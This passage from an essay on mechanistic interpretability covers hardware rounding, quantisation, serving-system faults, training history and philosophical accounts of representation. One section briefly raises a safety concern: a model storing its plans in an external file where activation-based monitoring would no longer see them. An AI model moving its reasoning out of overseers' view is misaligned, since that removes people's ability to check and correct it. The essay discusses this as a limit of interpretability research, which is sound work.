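A tiny rounding error can have a large effect when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, after the same text, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The two runs therefore picked different words, and because each word became part of the input for the next forward pass, the runs' inputs differed from then on.

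Fixing the order of addition for all batch sizes removes the variation in results within one device, but the results still depend on the GPU's architecture, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

Whether a circuit explanation has to account for rounding depends on the question. A circuit that ignores rounding could still explain why the model places Feynman's birth in New York, as both continuations do, and why "Queens" and "New York City" are both likely. But it couldn't explain why one run continued with "Queens" and another with "New York City", because the runs differed only in their rounding. The circuit's rule for computing each layer's activations from the previous layer's is slightly inexact, and when two continuations are nearly tied, the small differences it omits determine which one the model outputs.

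The configuration also matters for experiments on circuits. In the example above, changing it moved a token's probability by about 3 percentage points. If a researcher ran a model normally in one configuration and with an ablation in another, an effect of that size could be due to rounding alone. Researchers can avoid this by using the same configuration for both runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim about reproducibility is right for experiments of this kind if the researcher fixes the batch, the software version and the type of GPU as well as the weights and the input.

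### Rounding the weights

The studies above changed how a machine calculates with a given set of weights. Companies also round the weights themselves, often to 8 or 4 bits, so that a model needs less memory. This rounding, called quantisation, might remove features found in the original model.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan ran the original and quantised versions of each model on the same text, used the same sparse autoencoder for both, and measured how closely each feature's strength correlated between them across tokens. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9. The last column of the table gives the change in Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a negative number is an improvement.

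| Bits per weight | Pythia: features surviving | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | -5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than before, but almost a fifth of its features no longer counted as surviving, and at 6 bits that share rose to about half.

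The survival rates depend heavily on the threshold. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features survive if the cut-off is 0.8 instead of 0.9, but only 44% survive if it is 0.95. The features that don't survive are probably blurred rather than destroyed, since none of Gemma's fell below a correlation of 0.5 at 6 bits. Duan used a simple rounding method and didn't test whether the changed features still have the same causal effects.

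Other measures give mixed results. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation left the number of dead neurons (units that never become active) largely unchanged. This is compatible with Duan's result, because a unit can stay active while its responses change. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared heatmaps of the image regions behind a classifier's decisions before and after 4-bit quantisation. With one heatmap method, the correlation was 0.98 for one architecture and 0.28 for another. However, heatmaps don't identify circuits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes mechanistic work on quantised models as still preliminary.

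Quantisation changes the weights, so it isn't strictly a change of hardware. It produces a second network that behaves much like the first, but Duan's results suggest that similar behaviour isn't enough evidence that an explanation of the first network holds for the second.

### A linear network that isn't linear

In the rounding cases so far, the circuit computes the result and the hardware adds a little noise. The hardware's arithmetic can also perform part of the computation.

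Without a nonlinear function such as relu between them, multiple layers are equivalent to a single weighted sum. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an exception that arises from how computers handle very small numbers. The smallest positive number that float32 stores at full precision is 2^-126, or about 10^-38. Some software keeps smaller numbers in a less precise form, while other software replaces them with zero, which is a nonlinear operation.

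A version of network B without relu shows how this can matter. Let the first hidden unit be x1 + x2 and the second 0.6·x1 + 0.6·x2. The network divides the second unit by 2^126, multiplies it by 2^126 again, and returns the first unit minus 5/3 of the second. On paper, the division and multiplication cancel, and the output is (x1 + x2) - (x1 + x2), which is 0 for every input. On a machine that replaces small numbers with zero, the result is different:

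- With no inputs on, both units are 0 and the output is 0.
- With one input on, the second unit shrinks to 0.6·2^-126, which is too small, so the machine replaces it with 0. The output is 1 - 0 = 1.
- With both on, it shrinks only to 1.2·2^-126, which the machine keeps. The output is 2 - (5/3)·1.2 = 0.

The network computes exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can do, and the computation depends entirely on the machine's treatment of small numbers.

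OpenAI found weights that used this effect to recognize handwritten digits. A linear network trained in the usual way got 92% of the test images right. The usual method calculates updates from the network's formula, which leaves out the rounding. OpenAI therefore used evolution strategies, which estimate updates by trying variations of the weights, and kept the activations small enough for the effect to occur. The same linear network then got 96.7% right.

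A circuit explanation based only on the weights would wrongly describe this network as a single weighted sum. The only fact about the chip it needs to add is that numbers below 2^-126 become zero. This rule provides the network's nonlinearity, as relu does in other networks.

### Parts that no wire connects

In another well-known case, the missing cause doesn't appear in the design. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment from the mid-1990s with a reconfigurable chip, whose logic cells can change function and connections. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' periods are about five orders of magnitude longer.

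A computer evolved the circuit. It generated 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each, tested them on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best, with random mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path through the wiring that led to the output, which left only about half of the cells. He then fixed cells at constant values, a form of ablation, and measured whether the circuit got worse. Some cells mattered even though no path connected them to the output. He concluded that they must influence the rest of the circuit by some means other than the normal wires, probably through very local interactions with their neighbours.

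An explanation based on the wiring diagram would have left those cells out. The ablations revealed them only because Thompson worked on the chip itself; a simulation of the logic would not have included these interactions. His circuit isn't a neural network, and neural networks on ordinary chips are much less likely to work this way. Engineers design digital chips to keep such interactions from affecting results, and standard training calculates its updates from an idealised formula. Thompson and OpenAI instead used search methods that scored the running system, so the search could exploit anything the machine did.

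### Faults in the serving system

A deployed language model is part of a larger system that distributes requests, runs the network and uses the network's output probabilities to pick tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the system that serves its Claude models, which run on three kinds of chip.

The first fault sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. The second was a setup error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so the answer to an English question could contain Thai characters.

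The third fault involved a compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its system sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler had converted some of the later operations to 32 bits, so different operations gave different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code. Removing it exposed another fault, in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, this routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, although the same code worked correctly on ordinary processors. Whether the fault appeared could also depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

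A researcher who searched the network for a "Thai character circuit" would not have found the reason the Thai characters appeared. In the compiler case, a circuit explanation could have been entirely correct about why the model favoured a certain token, and the user would still have received a different one. Anyone who investigated by loading the same weights onto another machine would probably have found that the network worked normally.

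### Three kinds of transparency

Explaining these cases requires different kinds of knowledge. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data. Creel argues that a system can have one kind without the others, and that the most useful kind depends on the task.

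A circuit explanation mainly provides functional transparency about the algorithm a network has learned. It also provides something like structural transparency by showing which parts of the network carry out each step, but it normally doesn't describe the code that multiplies the matrices. It provides almost no run transparency, which someone would need to explain why two of the Feynman answers differ.

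Information about a network's circuits can't replace information about how the hardware and software ran it, or vice versa. Engineers couldn't have located the compiler fault from a complete account of Claude's circuits, and a complete record of what the chips did in one run wouldn't explain why Claude can correctly state where Feynman was born.

### When the substrate changes

Some AI safety researchers argue more broadly that the findings and tools of circuit research fit a particular substrate, meaning the environment in which a system runs. Developers will keep changing this environment by adopting new architectures, connecting models to tools and external memory, or eventually letting AI systems modify themselves. Findings about the old systems may then not apply to the new ones, which would weaken any safety assurance that depends on those findings.

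Understanding how a computation runs on one kind of hardware may not help with another. For example, Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and it can imitate any computer. But understanding in detail how a program runs on that grid wouldn't help anyone debug the same program on a laptop. Similarly, knowing how an ordinary computer finds the prime factors of a number is little help in doing it on a quantum computer.

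The argument is about whether findings transfer, so even if it is correct, an explanation can still be true of the system that researchers studied. "Substrate" also refers to both the physical machine and the network's architecture in this argument, and the answer is different for each.

Rabiza's view that a network's parts are medium-independent is a good answer when only the machine changes. An explanation of the network still applies on any machine that produces the same numbers, or numbers close enough to preserve the phenomenon being explained.

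This reply doesn't work if the architecture changes, but then the network is new and its algorithm may be too. The quantum example is such a case, because a quantum computer uses a different algorithm to factorise numbers rather than running the ordinary one on different parts. We shouldn't expect an explanation of one algorithm to explain another.

The practical worry remains despite this reply. Suppose researchers can reliably detect plans in a model's activations, and a developer then lets the model store its plans in an external file. Everything the researchers said about the network may still be true, but part of the planning now happens outside it, so an explanation of the network alone would no longer cover all of the planning.

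### A test for including the hardware

Hardware belongs in an explanation if changing it, while keeping the weights and the input fixed, changes the phenomenon. The explanation of network B could leave out the chip because the chip was conditionally irrelevant, meaning that changing it made no such difference. Researchers can often easily test this by repeating a run on another type of GPU, with a different batch size or in float32.

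Whether the hardware changes what a network does depends on how precisely researchers describe the behavior. The model placed Feynman's birth in New York in all 1,000 runs, but it continued with "Queens" in only some of them. For Yuan and colleagues' reasoning model, accuracy on the larger mathematics test was fairly stable across machines, but the exact wording of its answers was not.

The test also needs a stated range of machines. A chip with faulty memory can change almost any output, but that shouldn't make memory part of every explanation. A reasonable range would be the machines on which people run the network, as long as they work as intended. By this standard, the compiler fault helps explain why some of Claude's answers went wrong in August 2025, but not how Claude normally answers questions.

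If the hardware does change the phenomenon, the explanation needs to include only the hardware feature that makes the difference. For the linear version of network B, that feature is whether the machine replaces very small numbers with zero. Two chips with completely different designs will both compute exclusive-or if they make this replacement, and either chip will return 0 for every input if a programmer turns it off.

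## Can a network be explained without saying how it was trained?

The explanation of how network B works is the same whether a person wrote its weights or gradient descent found them. This suggests an explanation can leave out training history, much as it can leave out the chip the network runs on. Some researchers disagree, or at least think explanations that leave out this history are often wrong.

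### The argument from fixed weights

The case for leaving history out is short:

1. A network's architecture, weights and input fix every activation and the output, apart from rounding.
2. Training affects the output only by setting the weights.
3. An explanation of how a network computes something only has to describe how its output depends on its input, by way of the weights and activations.
4. Therefore, two networks with the same architecture and weights have the same how-explanation, whatever their pasts.

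Woodward's conditional irrelevance applies to training history as it does to voltages. Once the input and weights are given, the history doesn't change the probability of any output: P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights). Philosophers also say that the weights "screen off" the history.

The conclusion also covers interventions. Ablating the second hidden unit has the same effect on the handwritten network B and on a trained copy. No experiment on the forward pass could tell the two apart, so such experiments support any given explanation equally for both.

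A complete record of training also determines a network's output, because the starting weights, the data and the update rule together determine the final weights. But the record doesn't describe any step between input and output, so the argument doesn't extend to it. Someone who had the record could rebuild the network, but would then have to study the weights to find those steps. The weights matter to a how-explanation because the network uses them to compute each step, not merely because they determine the output.

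### Where the argument stops

The argument doesn't cover why network B counts its inputs, since the answer differs between the handwritten network and the trained copy. It also doesn't cover what another training run would produce, which may be a different network, as Theiss and colleagues found for exclusive-or.

An explanation based only on the current weights can also fail for a network that is still learning. With plain gradient descent, the next update depends only on the current weights and the next batch of data, so two identical copies stay identical if they see the same data. But most language models learn with an optimiser called Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, which give the direction in which each weight should change. Two copies with the same weights but different averages would have different weights after the next update, even on the same data.

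In practice, explaining a network without its training history is limited by what researchers can work out from its weights. They can work out the full explanation for network B, which has nine parameters. For a model with billions, they have hypotheses about some of the components and can run a limited number of experiments. A complete understanding of the weights would make the training history redundant, but nobody has that for a large model, so the history might still help researchers choose between hypotheses.

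### The case for studying training

Saphra (2023) warns in *Interpretability Creationism* that researchers who look only at a finished network tend to tell just-so stories. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honouring a guest. Only an account of how the cuckoo's role evolved showed that the bird was being tricked. Researchers may misread structures in a network in similar ways. Some structures may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects of training that never had a use.

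Saphra argues that intervening on a structure may not reveal what it does, because the intervention may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the network may then behave erratically whether or not the structure matters. This objection is serious because interventions would otherwise let researchers explain a network without its history. But Saphra also grants that causal claims require interventions, and that some simple claims need no history. Researchers can establish that a neuron activates in the presence of some property by studying the finished network, just as people knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution.

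One of Saphra's own projects shows what training history can add. Saphra's colleagues had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which generalised differently. The team could not tell from the finished networks whether training had trapped them in separate regions or whether one cluster was just an earlier stage on the way to the other. They then looked at checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, and found that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, though some others moved to the better cluster. Saphra recommends that researchers routinely repeat any analysis of a final network on several checkpoints.

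In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, argue more broadly that most mechanistic interpretability explains what computations a model performs but not why they developed or how to instil them. They think a science of AI should be able to predict a model's properties from its training setup, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that reliably gives the desired result. They cite an experiment on grammar as a good example. Its researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop internal syntactic structure and then improve at grammar. By changing when the structure appeared, they confirmed that it led to the improvement.

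This line of work is sometimes called developmental interpretability, and Barez and colleagues list it among six orientations in current research.

Biderman and colleagues respond to four opposing views. The first is that engineering needs no theory as long as systems keep improving. They reply that without a theory, developers can't anticipate failures, and that success at one scale is weak evidence of success at the next. The second is that networks are too complex, or training too random, for theory to be possible. They reply that scaling laws already predict a model's average error from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, and that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes. The third is that AI systems should take over the research and people should accept results they can't follow. They think this would produce better models without any understanding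 of how those models fail. The fourth, held by some safety researchers, is that reducing harm can't wait for theory. They accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame the habit of patching finished models for recurrent problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). This explanation is plausible, but it will be hard to confirm until someone trains a model that resists jailbreaks by design.

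The argument from fixed weights is separate from these four views. Someone can accept it and still agree with Biderman and colleagues that the origins of a mechanism are the more interesting subject. It conflicts only with their further claim, in the same paper, that neglecting origins can make claims about the finished network misleading.

### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that understanding a neural network mainly means understanding its architecture, objective and learning rule. These fit in perhaps a hundred lines of code, while the trained network has millions of weights, too many for anyone to comprehend. They suggest that neuroscientists, too, may find the rules of learning and development easier to understand than the brain that results.

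The training recipe is more compact, but it explains something different. Theiss and colleagues used one recipe and got networks that compute different functions, so the recipe can't explain why a particular network gives a particular output. Adding the random seed would determine the network, but like the complete training record, it wouldn't describe any step of the network's computation.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a division of labour in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a "learning mechanics" to emerge, a mathematical theory that predicts how training proceeds and what it produces. They are optimistic because researchers know the architecture, data, objective and learning rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient, which leaves complexity as the obstacle. Parts of the theory already exist, such as exact solutions for simplified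 networks and laws relating error to scale.

Learning mechanics would mostly describe coarse statistics, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, which would presumably include network B. They want mechanistic interpretability to be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics to be its physics. On this view, circuit explanations are still needed, because we can't tell from a law about average error which heads in a given model copy a name.

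The claim that ignoring history leads to mistakes about finished networks is best judged by cases.

### Class-selective neurons

Some neurons in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one category of image than to the rest. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognises dogs by means of its dog neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this preference with an index:

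selectivity = (m - r) / (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation for all other classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron with m = 3 and r = 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

Ablation can show what happens when a network loses a selective neuron, but not whether networks need to develop such neurons. It can also miss an important property if several neurons share it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective, adding a term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. With a penalty, one network's accuracy on a set of small images rose by more than 2 percentage points. Another network, trained on a different set, lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 points when selectivity fell almost to zero.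 Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network.

If networks don't need selective neurons, it is puzzling that they form them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked the selectivity index in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, over 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell partway back within a few epochs in the early and intermediate layers. Ablating the most selective neurons in those layers did more damage early in training than later. Penalizing selectivity from the start of training harmed accuracy for as long as the penalty stayed on, while a penalty that started after the first epoch had little effect.

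Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the early and intermediate layers are left over from a brief period in training when the network needed them. In the last group of layers, however, selectivity stays high, and ablating selective neurons remains more harmful than ablating random ones. They tested only image classifiers, so the result may not hold for language models.

Biderman and colleagues rightly cite this as a case where training history explained a misleading finding, but history played a smaller part in correcting the finding than their example might suggest. Earlier researchers had already found, by ablating neurons in finished networks, that many selective neurons contribute little to accuracy. That was enough to reject the story about dog neurons, at least outside the last layers. The training experiments explained why the neurons were there and showed that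 networks could have done without most of their selectivity.

### Large coordinates in the residual stream

A transformer's residual stream is a list of numbers. A few positions in that list, or coordinates, often hold values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these large values line up with single coordinates, rather than what the coordinates represent.

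There is no obvious reason for features in the residual stream to align with individual coordinates. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices. If we rotated the stream, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old ones, and adjusted all the matrices to compensate, the network would compute the same function. We would therefore expect features to point in arbitrary directions, and a large feature to be spread over many coordinates.

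To measure the departure from this, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of their average square. It is 3 for values from a bell curve, which is what arbitrary directions should give. If a single coordinate out of 1,280 held all the activation, it would be about 1,280. Their 200-million-parameter model was far above 3. They then tested possible causes:

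- **Normalisation.** Transformers repeatedly rescale the stream, and the usual method treats coordinates individually. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that doesn't. It performed just as well, and its large values were, if anything, more extreme.
- **Rounding.** Keeping large and small values in separate coordinates might preserve precision. But rotating a finished model changed its error less than a new random seed would. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, and these learned equally well. The stream's kurtosis was then almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the large values appeared inside the layers instead.
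- **The optimiser.** Adam scales the update of each weight separately, according to that weight's own recent gradients, so it treats the coordinates in which a computer stores the weights as special. This was the main suspect left, and Elhage and colleagues blamed it only provisionally.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, explain why the choice of optimiser matters. Rotating a network's parameters, training it with plain gradient descent and then undoing the rotation gives the same network as training without the rotation, but using Adam gives a different one.

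Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *From Attention to Activation* by training similar models with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp and about 3 with plain gradient descent. The comparison is imperfect because gradient descent also produced the worst model. But Kaul and colleagues then built a variant of Adam that works on rotated gradients, and it removed the large values without making the model worse. Adam's separate treatment of each coordinate therefore seems to be the main cause of the large values.

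Kaul and colleagues suspect that the large coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature, since the same ones are large whatever the input. But the origin of these values doesn't establish that. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the most extreme values, which occur at a single position in the text, influence what attention heads attend to, and removing them can make a model worse. A network can evidently work without such values if it never develops them, but one that develops them during training may come to depend on them.

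Ordinary coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary either. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026) matched each coordinate in one language model with the most similar coordinate in another. The average correlation was 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. In a separate comparison of models saved during training, the difference was close to zero at the start and grew over time. Individual coordinates also tracked some grammatical and semantic properties better than random directions did, though the best possible rotation did much better. De Varda and colleagues mention the Adam optimiser as one possible cause, but even if an optimiser gives a coordinate its special role, the coordinate can still carry information about language.

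### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes B more likely to be predicted next. The induction head relies on an earlier head that copies information from each token to the one after it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied how these heads form in 34 transformers.

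The induction heads appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which Olsson and colleagues measured by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

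Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on training. Models with one layer normally can't form induction heads, because the circuit needs two heads in sequence. When the researchers modified the architecture so that a single head could combine a token with the one before it, one-layer models improved as well, and deeper models improved earlier than usual. Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduced their ability to learn from context, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Olsson and colleagues cautioned that their evidence was better for when the heads form than for the end of training, because the mechanism might change in between.

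A skill that depends on context can fade during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a ninth to label. The network could copy the label from a matching image in the sequence or, because the labels never changed during training, memorise them in its weights. To see which it did, the researchers swapped the labels. The networks first learned to use the sequence and later stopped doing so, although their error on the training task kept falling. Earlier experiments in the same setting had ended before the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, and these networks were much simpler than language models.

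In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The activations of function vector heads encode the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as translating a word. To identify these heads, Yin and Steinhardt took each head's average activation on prompts with correct examples, inserted it into a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

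Ablating either induction heads or function vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. But heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as it did when random heads were ablated. Ablating function vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

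Yin and Steinhardt followed individual attention heads through training in seven models. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism, but they don't rule out that some of these heads implement both mechanisms.

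Biderman and colleagues describe this as models relying less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. That description fits Singh's small networks better than Yin and Steinhardt's language models, where another mechanism for using the context takes over. Part of the apparent change comes from measuring success differently. On Olsson's measure, the difference in error between early and late tokens, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters.

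The evidence about the finished models came from ablations, so it doesn't depend on the training checkpoints. The checkpoints help explain why the two kinds of head resemble each other, and therefore why cruder ablations made induction heads look more important than they are. They also show that an explanation should specify the stage of training it describes. This is consistent with the argument from fixed weights, because a network's weights at step 1,000 differ from its weights at step 143,000.

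### Two networks that draw one image

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs agree much more completely than those of networks A and B. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture that records everything the network does. One network, which draws a skull, comes from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred images over many generations with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

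Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. The evolved network's neurons built up the image from orderly parts. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found what they call a fractured entangled representation, in which pieces of one concept were in separate places and pieces of different concepts interfered with each other. Changing a weight was much more likely to change the picture in a meaningful way in the evolved network than in the trained one. Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network to spaghetti code, in which copies of the same logic recur in slightly different forms.

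Large models may have the same flaw and generalise less well because of it, but this is a hypothesis based on a toy case. The comparison between evolution and gradient descent also doesn't isolate the learning rule, because evolution could add neurons and choose their activation functions, while gradient descent had a fixed architecture and a single target.

For a how-explanation, even complete knowledge of a network's outputs is not enough, because it would not reveal the network's internal organisation. The two skull networks have different weights and need different explanations, which is consistent with the argument from fixed weights. A researcher could see the difference without knowing which network had evolved, but knowing this beforehand would help, because the researcher would then know not to expect one distinct part for each concept.

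### History as content and as evidence

A statement about training belongs in an explanation if the rest of the explanation doesn't answer the question without it. For example, a good answer to "Why do a few coordinates hold such large values?" has to mention the optimiser, and a good answer to "Why do early layers contain selective neurons that they hardly need?" has to mention the first epoch of training.

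If the question is instead how a model uses the examples in its prompt, an answer in terms of function vector heads is just as complete without the fact that many of them began as induction heads. That fact is evidence for the explanation rather than part of it, though it may have helped researchers find the answer or trust it.

Evidence from training can mislead, because a structure that arose as a by-product may still do something now, as the large coordinates do, and a head that once performed induction may have stopped. Claims about a finished network therefore need to be tested on that network. But if Saphra is right that ablations can themselves cause erratic behaviour, those tests aren't fully reliable either, and evidence from training is valuable because it doesn't share that weakness.

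Separating how a network works from how it was trained assumes that researchers can say what a component represents without referring to its training. If calling a unit a curve detector implies something about how it came to respond to curves, the description might be true of one network but not of another with the same weights and a different history, even though both do the same arithmetic.

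## Does what a feature represents depend on its past?

Circuit explanations describe features in ordinary words. A researcher might label one direction in a language model "the name that is repeated" because it becomes active when a name appears a second time, and another "refusal" because strengthening it makes the model decline requests. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between what causes a component to activate and what effects its activation has, and think a description should preferably cover both.

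Knowing what a unit computes doesn't settle whether a label of this kind is correct. Anyone can check that the second hidden unit of network B computes relu(x1 + x2 - 1), but that alone doesn't establish whether the unit represents "both inputs are on".

### Three criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts three criteria for language models from the philosophy of cognitive science. Activations at some point in a network represent a property of the input if:

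- they carry information about the property (information);
- the network uses that information to perform its task (use);
- they could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property (misrepresentation).

She treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, since different theories will interpret them differently.

Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property: I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z | h), where Z is the property, h is the activations and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the four binary inputs to exclusive-or are equally likely and Z is whether both are on. Then H(Z) is about 0.81 bits. Network B's hidden units determine Z, so they carry 0.81 bits. Network A's hidden units are both 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), which leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so they carry 0.31 bits.

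Use is a stronger condition than the presence of information, because a network might not use information that a researcher can find in it. Harding's test for use is to remove the information about one property, leave the information about other properties intact, and see whether the network's output gets worse.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests this happens because the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, shifting the activations towards "noun" should improve the output. This test relies on two standards from outside the network, the true label ("noun") and a measure of how good each output is. Harding stipulates both as part of the task, which is reasonable for grammar, where linguists can supply the answers.

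### Why error needs a standard

Information alone can't provide a standard of error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information in this sense is always true. A rock warmed by the air carries information about the temperature, much as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer can be wrong about it. The natural explanation is that the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature and the rock doesn't.

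The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a related difficulty the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats as a test for any theory of representation. Suppose a unit fires on dogs and, in poor light, on some cats. If it represents whatever makes it fire, then it represents "dog or cat in poor light", and firing on those cats is not an error.

Some researchers would drop the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, so it needn't be a criterion for recognising representations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers it a condition that a theory of content should satisfy, rather than something that helps determine content. These arguments seem right about how to find representations, since nobody has to observe a feature misrepresenting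 something before labelling it. But researchers who explain an error by saying that the model *mistook* a noun for a verb still need a standard for when a representation is wrong.

### Two accounts of function

Philosophers often look for the standard in a part's function, and there are two main accounts of what a function is.

In the causal-role account from Cummins's *Functional analysis* (1975), a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining how blood circulates, and to thump if we are explaining how a doctor hears a heartbeat through a stethoscope. Its function therefore depends on which capacity we choose to explain and not on the heart's past.

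On historical accounts, a part's function is the effect that explains why selection preserved it. Larry Wright (1973), Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander developed different versions of this view. Past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, not by thumping, so pumping is the function even of a heart that has stopped. In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, Godfrey-Smith (1998) regards the ability to explain error as an advantage of theories of this kind. He also notes their controversial consequence that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts.

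On Nicholas Shea's account (2018), what an internal state represents depends partly on its past. The account requires internal states to have useful relations to the world, such as correlation, and to interact in an algorithm that serves some task. Natural selection or learning can establish the task. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this idea to training, where an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour in the past.

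Gradient descent may not be a form of selection, because it calculates each change to the weights from the network's error, whereas mutations are random. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) suggests that the training data may act as a selector, because features that fire in many contexts receive more of the gradient signal and are less likely to disappear. Shea's account avoids most of this dispute because it accepts learning as well as selection.

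### A network made by chance

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1987) imagined Swampman, a creature that forms by chance and is identical to a human being, molecule for molecule. It has no ancestors, so selection hasn't given its parts any functions. On a purely historical account, its thoughts then seem to have no content, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls "an arguably bad result".

The same accident is much more likely for a small network. Network B has nine parameters, each a whole number from -2 to 2. A program that picks each parameter at random from these five values will produce network B about once in two million attempts (5^9 = 1,953,125). Suppose such a program produces network B on its first attempt, and gradient descent produces another copy with the same weights.

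On the causal-role account, the chance copy's second hidden unit represents "both inputs are on", just as the trained copy's does, because both units carry the same information and the output depends on them in the same way. On a historical account, only the trained copy's unit represents anything. The chance copy's unit correlates with the inputs equally well, but no process produced or preserved it because of that correlation.

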